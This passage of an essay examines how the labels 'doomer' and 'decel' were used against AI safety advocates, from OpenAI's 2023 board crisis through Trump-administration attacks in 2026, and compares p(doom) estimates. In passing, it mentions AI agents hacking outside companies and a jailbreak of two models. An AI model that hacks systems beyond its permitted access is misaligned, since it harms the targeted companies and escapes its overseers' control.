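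Several of the people involved testified in 2026, after Musk sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Newsday also reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) described similar testimony from a former director.

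Murati gave the clearest example involving safety. She described a conversation in which Altman said the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had told the truth, she answered, "no."

Altman denied the general charge, blaming "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the directors were right about Altman.

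The review's summary and the directors' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the trustees of a hospital learn that its director falsely told a surgeon that inspectors had approved a new operating theatre. They might fire him for lying even if they thought the theatre was safe. The lie would be especially serious because patients could die if the trustees couldn't rely on what he said, but firing him for it wouldn't suggest that they opposed surgery.

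The dismissal was about safety roughly in the sense that the directors were supposed to make sure a dangerous technology benefited everyone, and they didn't think they could do that with a chief executive they couldn't believe. There is much less evidence that they fired him to slow AI down. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. The main worry was that Altman was gathering power within the company and escaping supervision. Jezos and Bayeslord, who also feared concentrated power, might have been expected to understand that complaint.

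The directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason on the first day, before the public turned against them and could have given them a motive to talk about honesty instead of safety. Their silence about the details was probably the main reason people believed the coup story. By the time fuller accounts came out, many people had already learned the words "doomer" and "decel" from that story. On 18 December, Quillette (2023) still described D'Angelo's deal to bring Altman back as keeping "a footing for the 'decel' camp".

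### The Cambridge Dictionary entry

On 29 July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary included "decel" in a blog post about new words, along with "e/acc" and "slop" (poor-quality content made by AI). It defined a decel in neutral terms, as someone who wants to slow down dangerously fast progress. Most signers of the 2023 pause letter could probably have accepted that as describing their views on AI.

The example sentence comes from TechCrunch's article of 20 November 2023, the Monday of the crisis, but it's about Musk and the other signers of that letter, not OpenAI's directors. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so the signers did want to slow AI development, and the example fits the definition well. But a reader who learned the word from the blog might not have realized that the signers could find it insulting.

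## How officials and campaign groups use the labels against regulation

In 2024 "doomer" and "decel" became part of the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill, which in its final form covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued those that broke the rules. The Center for AI Safety, whose campaign arm was one of the bill's sponsors, had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

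On X, accelerationists and some investors and open-source developers dismissed the bill's backers as doomers or decels. The labels gave legislators a reason to reject the bill without reading it or considering whether a safety plan was a good idea, because they portrayed its supporters as cultists or pessimists. "Decel" wasn't a very good description of the bill, which set no limit on how large a model could be or how quickly a company could build one. But the bill would have stopped a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, and the paperwork would have taken some time.

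In more sober formal objections, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator argued that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and that this would discourage open publication. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, but he also said California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. An AI safety advocate could have made the same point about not waiting, so the veto is poor evidence that the insults had persuaded him.

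### David Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

Federal officials took up the case against the doomers during Donald Trump's second administration. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the future of AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Marc Andreessen had made the same argument two years earlier about companies he called "bootleggers".

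David Sacks, the investor who in 2023 had wanted founders and investors to take over OpenAI's board, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his reasons. Sacks said the doomers had predicted that one leading model would begin to improve itself, reach AGI and leave every competitor behind. He replied that the best models performed about equally well and that companies kept overtaking one another. He estimated that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, which he thought made a monopoly unlikely. He expected start-ups to build specialised products on top of the general models. He added that models still needed people to give them context and check their work, and that they were "still at zero" at setting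 their own objectives.

Sacks was criticizing an idea that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated for years, that a single AI system might suddenly pull ahead of the rest. By August 2025, none had. But many AI safety advocates never relied on that scenario. Scott Alexander, for example, expected gradual progress and was still quite worried. Close competition may even increase the risk, because a company only a few weeks ahead of its rivals can't spend long testing a model before releasing it.

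The point about objectives is weaker, because the paperclip machine in the standard example doesn't choose its own objective either. People give it one, and the trouble comes from how it carries out the job. Sacks limited his claim about the need for human supervision to the models of that summer by writing "right now". About a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that over the next few years AI would probably take a growing part in directing how it is developed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

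Sacks's "narratives" included predictions of mass unemployment, which he said were as overhyped as AGI itself. Lichtenberg responded with a survey showing that layoffs had jumped by 140% in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had forecast huge losses of white-collar jobs but rejected the label. In a podcast interview that July, he expressed what Fortune (2025) described as "profound anger" at being called a doomer.

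In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit yourself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy technology interests themselves, but also raised the question of whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while spending billions to advance it. Sacks denied targeting the company. According to Fortune (2025), he said Anthropic had deliberately presented itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" and warned that separate state laws would create a "patchwork" that stifled innovation.

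The patchwork argument is better than the accusation of capture because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A small company that has to follow fifty sets of rules needs more lawyers, even if well-meaning people wrote all fifty. But one federal law would solve that problem, so the argument is about who should regulate AI and doesn't show that nobody should.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

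In November 2025 Sacks blamed many Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", adapting President Eisenhower's phrase "military-industrial complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it.

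Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, by then a convicted fraudster. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had given by far the most. Sacks called the funding "propaganda money".

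Much of this is true. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that rich technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Their grants paid to train people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

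Some groups also pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit, had funded 30 projects to make videos and other content, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The videos on the British group ControlAI's YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its video-makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Weiss-Blatt called the whole ecosystem "a top down one", and she has a good case when it comes to paid publicity.

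"Propaganda money" is still a bad description of the whole billion, which also paid for technical research, such as the alignment work Open Philanthropy funded at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's programme would cost $1.2 million a year, or about 0.1% of the total. Other groups buy publicity too, so the real share is larger, but it can't be calculated from Weiss-Blatt's total.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed people's minds. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But China differs from the United States in many ways besides having fewer effective altruists, and any of them might explain the gap. Sacks would have a stronger case if American opinion of AI had worsened after the donors began spending, or if people who had seen the campaigns were more worried than similar people who hadn't.

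Evidence also suggests that Americans' main worry about AI isn't extinction, the fear that donors allegedly spent $1 billion to spread. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that people worried about cheating, bias and jobs. He added that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks supposed.

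Adelstein added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people agree that it's serious. This is right, and the same reasoning applies to Sacks, who by April 2026 had started a pro-AI super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Rich people paying to spread his arguments doesn't make them false. Open Philanthropy answered that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum thought so.

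Other super PACs had begun calling AI safety advocates "doomers" by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump among the PACs' backers. The groups accused the advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The accusation had some basis, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises that company's safety practices, denied that advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many people in the movement were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

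That spring someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The attack is a good reason for campaigners to be careful about how they describe the people who build AI, but it has no bearing on whether a government should require safety tests.

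### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's "hoax"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after about three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days his posts had more than 150 million views.

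Several colleagues said he had described their beliefs correctly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave his own estimate of more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. According to The Next Web, about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July urging the American government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, by contrast, worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everybody.

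Sacks, who now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned IPO until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower". This demand is defensible, since investors ought to know if a company's staff think its product might kill them. But Sacks and his All-In podcast co-hosts also suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI. If he believed that, he must have expected investigators to find that Coxon was lying or that somebody had used him.

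On 10 September Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought Coxon had combined fears of data centres, change and everything else in "one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) adds that Michael expected the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government to reduce any harm.

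Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. He had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company, which wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and the company sued. His part in the dispute doesn't make his argument wrong, but the argument has a weakness. Coxon had complained about a race between companies, and the first remedy Michael offered was the market, where those companies were already racing each other.

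Reporters asked Trump the same day whether he had concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). He worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Shultz (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that it probably reached a much larger audience than his earlier essays, which had an insular readership. Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models, and in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign". Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for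 a slower pace, after several episodes in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. The heads of four leading AI developers now met the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a "decel".

CNN summed up the official response in the headline "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer'", which it attributed to "one Trump official". The joke adapts "OK boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss older ones. Only "doomer" is in quotation marks, so the official may have supplied only that word. SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, a rewritten version of the story, gets the insult backwards by describing the official as "adopting the mantle of the 'doomer'" and agreeing with Amodei.

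That weekend, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify.

By Monday 14 September Trump was much angrier. In a series of posts on Truth Social, he called the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was being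 interviewed on stage at the All-In podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Over a speakerphone, Trump assured thousands of investors and executives that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump says "hoax" rather than "doomer" in the remarks that Basu quotes, though the article's headline describes his posts as a "war on AI doomers". The two accusations are nearly opposite, because a doomer sincerely expects a catastrophe and the author of a hoax knows there won't be one. Coxon looks much more like a sincere believer. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from making the company seem more powerful than it was. Leaving then is difficult to explain if he was taking part in a hoax, though it doesn't make him right about extinction.

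Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks also opposed regulation, but he had argued the previous autumn that the rules would cripple other companies instead. If Trump was right about whom the rules would hurt, Amodei was asking for something against his own interests, which would normally count as evidence that he meant it.

Sacks told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the effective altruist" and the most annoying chief executive in the country. Its headline told him to "Shut Up And Dribble", a phrase better known for its use against basketball players who express political opinions.

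### The memo about Dario Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, which they describe in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House wrote the memo. It described effective altruism as a fringe movement that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who created the movement's network. A passage called "The Anthropic knot" connected him with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband had once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

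The rest of the memo had less to do with AI. Its author accused effective altruists of caring more about foreigners than citizens and of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do study whether shrimp can suffer. The author also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but didn't tie any of these directly to Amodei. These subjects might well matter to legislators who had no opinion about safety tests.

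Amodei wasn't a founder of effective altruism, which Roytburg credits to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Amodei has repeatedly said he isn't a member, and his sister has said she doesn't "identify with that terminology". But the family connection and the early investments are real, and Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from the movement. Someone could reasonably look into all this to find out whether the company's policies came from effective altruism, but they would learn little about whether AI is dangerous.

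Politics also had a lot to do with the choice of Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Altman, Musk and Hassabis had asked for a slower pace too, but Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, and his company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered him an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety, and one senior official recalled that the White House had once discouraged a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird". "Doomer" did not simply mean someone who wanted AI to slow down, since it was not applied to Altman, who was reportedly going to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

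Like some of Trump's supporters, a Democratic donor disliked effective altruism, telling Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. This donor too had a financial interest in the matter, having put money in an AI company.

### Tyler Johnston's analysis of 10,000 tweets

Tyler Johnston, a writer for the newsletter Model Republic, saw so many insults in quick succession in September that he suspected an organised campaign. To investigate, he used AI tools to help him run keyword searches on X, collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*).

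Some critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and others linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Johnston found that people had long made versions of these arguments, but that each one spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. He thought Amodei's essay probably explained the interest in METR.

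Many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political operatives. Johnston names Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and three campaign groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears of extinction as corporate hype.

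He concludes that the charge of running a concerted influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and says any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His claim is more careful than Sacks's, and at least part of it is easy to check because he gives names.

His method can't show how much of the backlash came from the industry, though, because he picked the accounts for promoting it. Suppose 50,000 people criticised AI safety advocates that month and 500 of them had ties to the industry. That is 1%. If those 500 posted far more often than everyone else, somebody looking for the loudest accounts could easily end up with a list on which half had industry ties. Both figures would be correct, but only the first describes the critics as a whole. (The loudest accounts do matter,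 since people with large followings can set the terms of an argument.)

The sorting could also go wrong. A keyword search for "doomer cult" finds people who object to the phrase and misses people who make the same accusation in different words. AI tools can recognise some of these cases, but sarcasm is hard for anyone to classify. To check the sorting, two people could classify a sample by hand, without seeing the AI's answers, and compare the results.

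One would also expect the September spike without any coordination. When a resignation gets 150 million views, thousands of people respond at once, and those who follow the same podcasts use similar words. Payments, shared drafts or identical posts from accounts falsely presented as unconnected would be better evidence of a campaign. The White House memo is some evidence that people were preparing material privately, but it began circulating about two weeks after the spike.

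Johnston takes a side himself, and this affects his categories. He counts "existing liability laws are enough" as a line of attack along with "doomer cult", but the first is a policy argument that a person could make politely and in good faith. It may be mistaken, since courts couldn't award damages if AI caused human extinction. Grouping it with insults makes the campaign look larger and ruder than it may have been.

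### How Trump could be a "decel president"

404 Media used the phrase "decel president" in a headline about Trump, although Basu calls him an AI accelerationist "from the start". In the article, 404 Media mocks effective accelerationists, saying they "methodically blew off each of their toes" by helping to put him in power.

The phrase could fit his administration's treatment of Anthropic. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick reported on Techdirt that the cause was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. He recalled that venture capitalists who supported Trump had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models, and said they cheered when Trump's administration did so.

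Trump soon warmed to Amodei, at least for the summer. In an interview quoted by Quartz (2026), he called Amodei "nice" and "smart" and praised him for responding quickly to the order. When asked whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, Trump said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

Trump isn't a decel by the dictionary definition, because he doesn't think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He slowed down one company's models for other reasons, so 404 Media's phrase is accurate only as a description of what his policies did. Still, the episode complicates Beff Jezos's claim that slowing technology and seeking control are the same goal, because Trump's administration took control of who could use an advanced model while promising to win the race.

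Platformer had already applied the other label, "doomer," to the administration in a headline about an "AI doomer moment." The headline referred to officials who had shown near contempt for AI safety in early 2025 and were reconsidering after they saw a powerful new model. The administration still used "doomer" against its critics in September, after both headlines had appeared.

### Whether the labels worked

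There is little sign that the labels made the public comfortable with fast, unregulated AI, if that was the aim. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that surveys showed most Americans supported government rules for AI. In the poll that Sacks had cited the previous autumn, only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Both findings predate the September insults, so they can't show how people reacted to those.

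Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week in September than in the whole previous year. He adds that many lawmakers began calling for regulation. Coxon's resignation, the news coverage and the insults came at nearly the same time, so the polling can't separate their effects.

The labels may still have had an effect. Even more people might have wanted rules for AI if nobody had called its critics doomers. Or the insults may have backfired by drawing attention to Coxon.

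A pollster could separate these possibilities with an experiment that describes the same proposal for safety tests to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that "AI doomers" support it and the other that "AI safety researchers" do. Any large difference in support would come from the label. But the experiment would measure only the effect of hearing the word once, and many Americans had by then heard it for months.

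The labels may have been more useful with officials than with voters. Johnston thought the campaign was working in many ways and noted that the White House had joined in. Curi and Caputo say the memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind. Trump was receptive, but the memo can't have converted him, because he had opposed most AI regulation since taking office and had posted about the hoax a week before the memo began to circulate. Other Republicans were less receptive. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's warning, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee advanced models, had support from both parties.

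## Whom the labels group together

In *Don't be a decel*, an October 2023 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith grouped opponents of vaccines, solar power, nuclear power and AI together as "decels". He thought Americans should be proud of the research behind mRNA vaccines, which had won Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman a Nobel Prize that week, but a third of Republicans said they hadn't had a Covid shot. Solar panels had become very cheap, yet people who praised them online soon heard the objection that the sun doesn't always shine. Smith thought the 1970s campaign against nuclear power had perhaps achieved more than any other decel movement in modern times.

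He thought people mostly feared that AI would take their jobs. He mentioned extinction in only half a sentence, about a few online "rationalists" who were "still screaming" about Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

### Smith's test and his readers' exception

Smith wrote that most decels "probably wouldn't explicitly think of themselves this way", but that their attitudes and beliefs "end up working in that direction". By this test, someone can be a decel in effect without wanting less technology. For example, a person who fights a solar farm because it would spoil their view delays it as much as someone who hates electricity. The test has an advantage over Beff Jezos's theory that decels want control, because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives.

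Smith, though, gave several explanations for where decels came from. He thought people on the left resented rich technology founders, people on the right distrusted left-leaning scientists, and everybody was worn out after a decade of unrest. He also noted that fear of AI, unlike opposition to vaccines and solar power, wasn't especially partisan, with Republicans only slightly more negative about AI than Democrats. Three years later, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, and Democrats were the more concerned party in those that gave results by party. People who oppose Covid vaccines and people who worry about AI now probably tend to vote for different parties.

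Many Noahpinion readers objected in the comments. One agreed with Smith about most kinds of technological progress, "but AI is different". Another said that people should do a cost-benefit analysis instead of following a slogan. He or she argued that the analysis would favour going faster with most technologies but caution with AGI, because nearly half of surveyed researchers gave AGI at least a 10% chance of causing something like extinction. Several pointed out that the people worried about extinction included famous computer scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, many of whom had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that spring. One reader took "decel" as a deliberate echo of "incel" and was angry enough to consider cancelling his subscription.

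Some commenters weren't worried about AI. A computer scientist wrote that he and many influential colleagues didn't share these "alarmist beliefs", and another reader thought a pause would require a totalitarian state, which would be worse than the danger the pause was meant to prevent.

Making an exception for AI can look like special pleading, since opponents of nuclear power also thought their technology was different. One test is what else the person would make an exception for. Someone who accepts any technology unless it has a serious chance of killing everybody should also object to experiments that make deadly viruses more contagious. If she does, she is applying a principle, and Smith would have to show that it doesn't cover AI. He didn't try to do that in his essay, where he wrote a good deal about whether vaccines work and almost nothing about whether AI is safe.

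The test also depends on what counts as progress. One reader blamed renewable energy for Germany's high electricity prices and told Smith that, to the people he was attacking, he was the decelerationist. Most energy economists would side with Smith about solar panels, but they would have to argue about prices and power grids, because calling someone a "decel" doesn't settle the question.

Smith later became more worried about AI. In December 2025, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) compared people discussing superintelligence to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. A later Noahpinion post, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, has the subtitle "Things have gotten scarier since 2023." He had recently written that AI would inevitably disempower humanity, a couple of months after arguing that superintelligent AI would probably coexist with people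 peacefully. When readers asked what had changed his mind, he first answered "I was in a worse mood", because his rabbit was sick. In an interview with Liron Shapira, he also discussed AI agents, which can act on their own, as part of the reason. Becoming more worried about AI did not require him to be less supportive of other technologies, such as vaccines and solar panels.

### Four questions behind two words

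The argument between Smith and his readers involved at least four questions:

- How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe?
- Should companies develop AI more slowly?
- Is new technology welcome in general?
- Which of AI's harms matter most?

"Doomer" is mainly about the first question and "decel" about the second, but people often use either word as if it described someone's answers to all four. The press was still sorting everyone into two camps in September 2026, when Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) set Dario Amodei against Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

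The table below gives the answers of five real people and one invented one, an ordinary resident who opposes a data centre. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, represents the AI ethics critics, whose side he took in *The real AI fight* (Pluralistic, November 2023).

| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Slow AI down? | Technology in general | Harm that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
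| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Yes, by an international ban | Welcome; he looked forward to a transhumanist future | Everyone dies |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Prohibit superintelligence until it's safe | Welcome, especially in medicine | People lose control of AI, or it wipes them out |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | Yes, though he runs an AI company | Very welcome; he builds rockets | AI becomes too powerful too soon |
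| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Yes, if the whole industry does it | Very welcome; he hopes AI will cure diseases | A disaster on the scale of civilisation |
| Cory Doctorow | Thinks the fear is a distraction | Depends on the tool and its users | Welcome if it treats people decently | Biased or faulty systems, and damage to the climate |
| A resident near a planned data centre | May never have thought about it | Stop this building | May use a chatbot every day | Noise, water use and electricity bills |

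You can't predict a person's answers to all four questions from their answer to one. Yudkowsky and Musk both want AI to slow down, but Yudkowsky thinks nearly every path leads to extinction, while Musk thinks the odds are good enough to keep building. Yudkowsky didn't sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought its demands were too modest. Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, didn't sign it either, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. If her campaign succeeds, the resident might have the biggest effect on how fast AI develops that year, even if she has no opinion on the subject.

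"Decel" fits the third column of the table least well, because everyone listed could be happy with most new technology. Ordinary Americans made the same distinction in a September 2026 poll. They wanted AI development to slow but not stop and were optimistic about scientific advances, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Employees of AI companies also made it in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which begins with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then asks for ways to gain time. The signers include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, who have spent their careers speeding AI up.

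### What the p(doom) figures refer to

The percentages in the table are answers to different questions. In an October 2023 podcast interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate combined the risk that a model itself goes wrong with the risk that people, organisations or states do something terrible with one. It might therefore include a war fought with AI weapons, even if most of humanity survived.

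A widely copied list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Amodei's probability of doom alongside Yudkowsky's and Musk's, with a warning that definitions of "doom" differ. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) includes a similar warning and gives Musk's estimate as about 20%. In 2023, Hinton put the risk of AI destroying humanity at somewhere from 10% to 50%, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Axios gives a more recent estimate from him of 10–20%.

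| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom"; his book of that year says everyone dies | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | Reported October 2026 | AI kills everyone | Alexander |
| Hinton | 10–50% | 2023 | AI destroys humanity | Alexander |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Reported September 2026 | "Existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario" | Axios |
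| Musk | 10–30% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", not further defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Amodei | 10–25% | October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", not further defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

One person can give several estimates of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment non-profit, at 46%. In the 2023 post where he gave that number, it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. A journalist could truthfully print either number as his p(doom). In September 2026 Christiano gave a warning without a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic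 researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is less precise than a percentage about how likely the disaster is, but much clearer about what would happen and when.

Evan Hubinger's estimate, which caused such alarm that September, was of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's number is lower than the top of Amodei's range but more frightening, because it covers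 only human extinction, and only within ten years.

Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The figures for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, show how little the decimals mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his p(doom) as 99.9% and Axios gives it as 99.99%. Few people would notice the difference, although humanity's chance of surviving is ten times higher with the first figure.

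Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and gives low estimates of p(doom), and one that sees it as an agent people can't control and gives high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, which might explain why some of them aren't worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the finding doesn't show that reading about it would persuade the others.

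### How many researchers are doomers?

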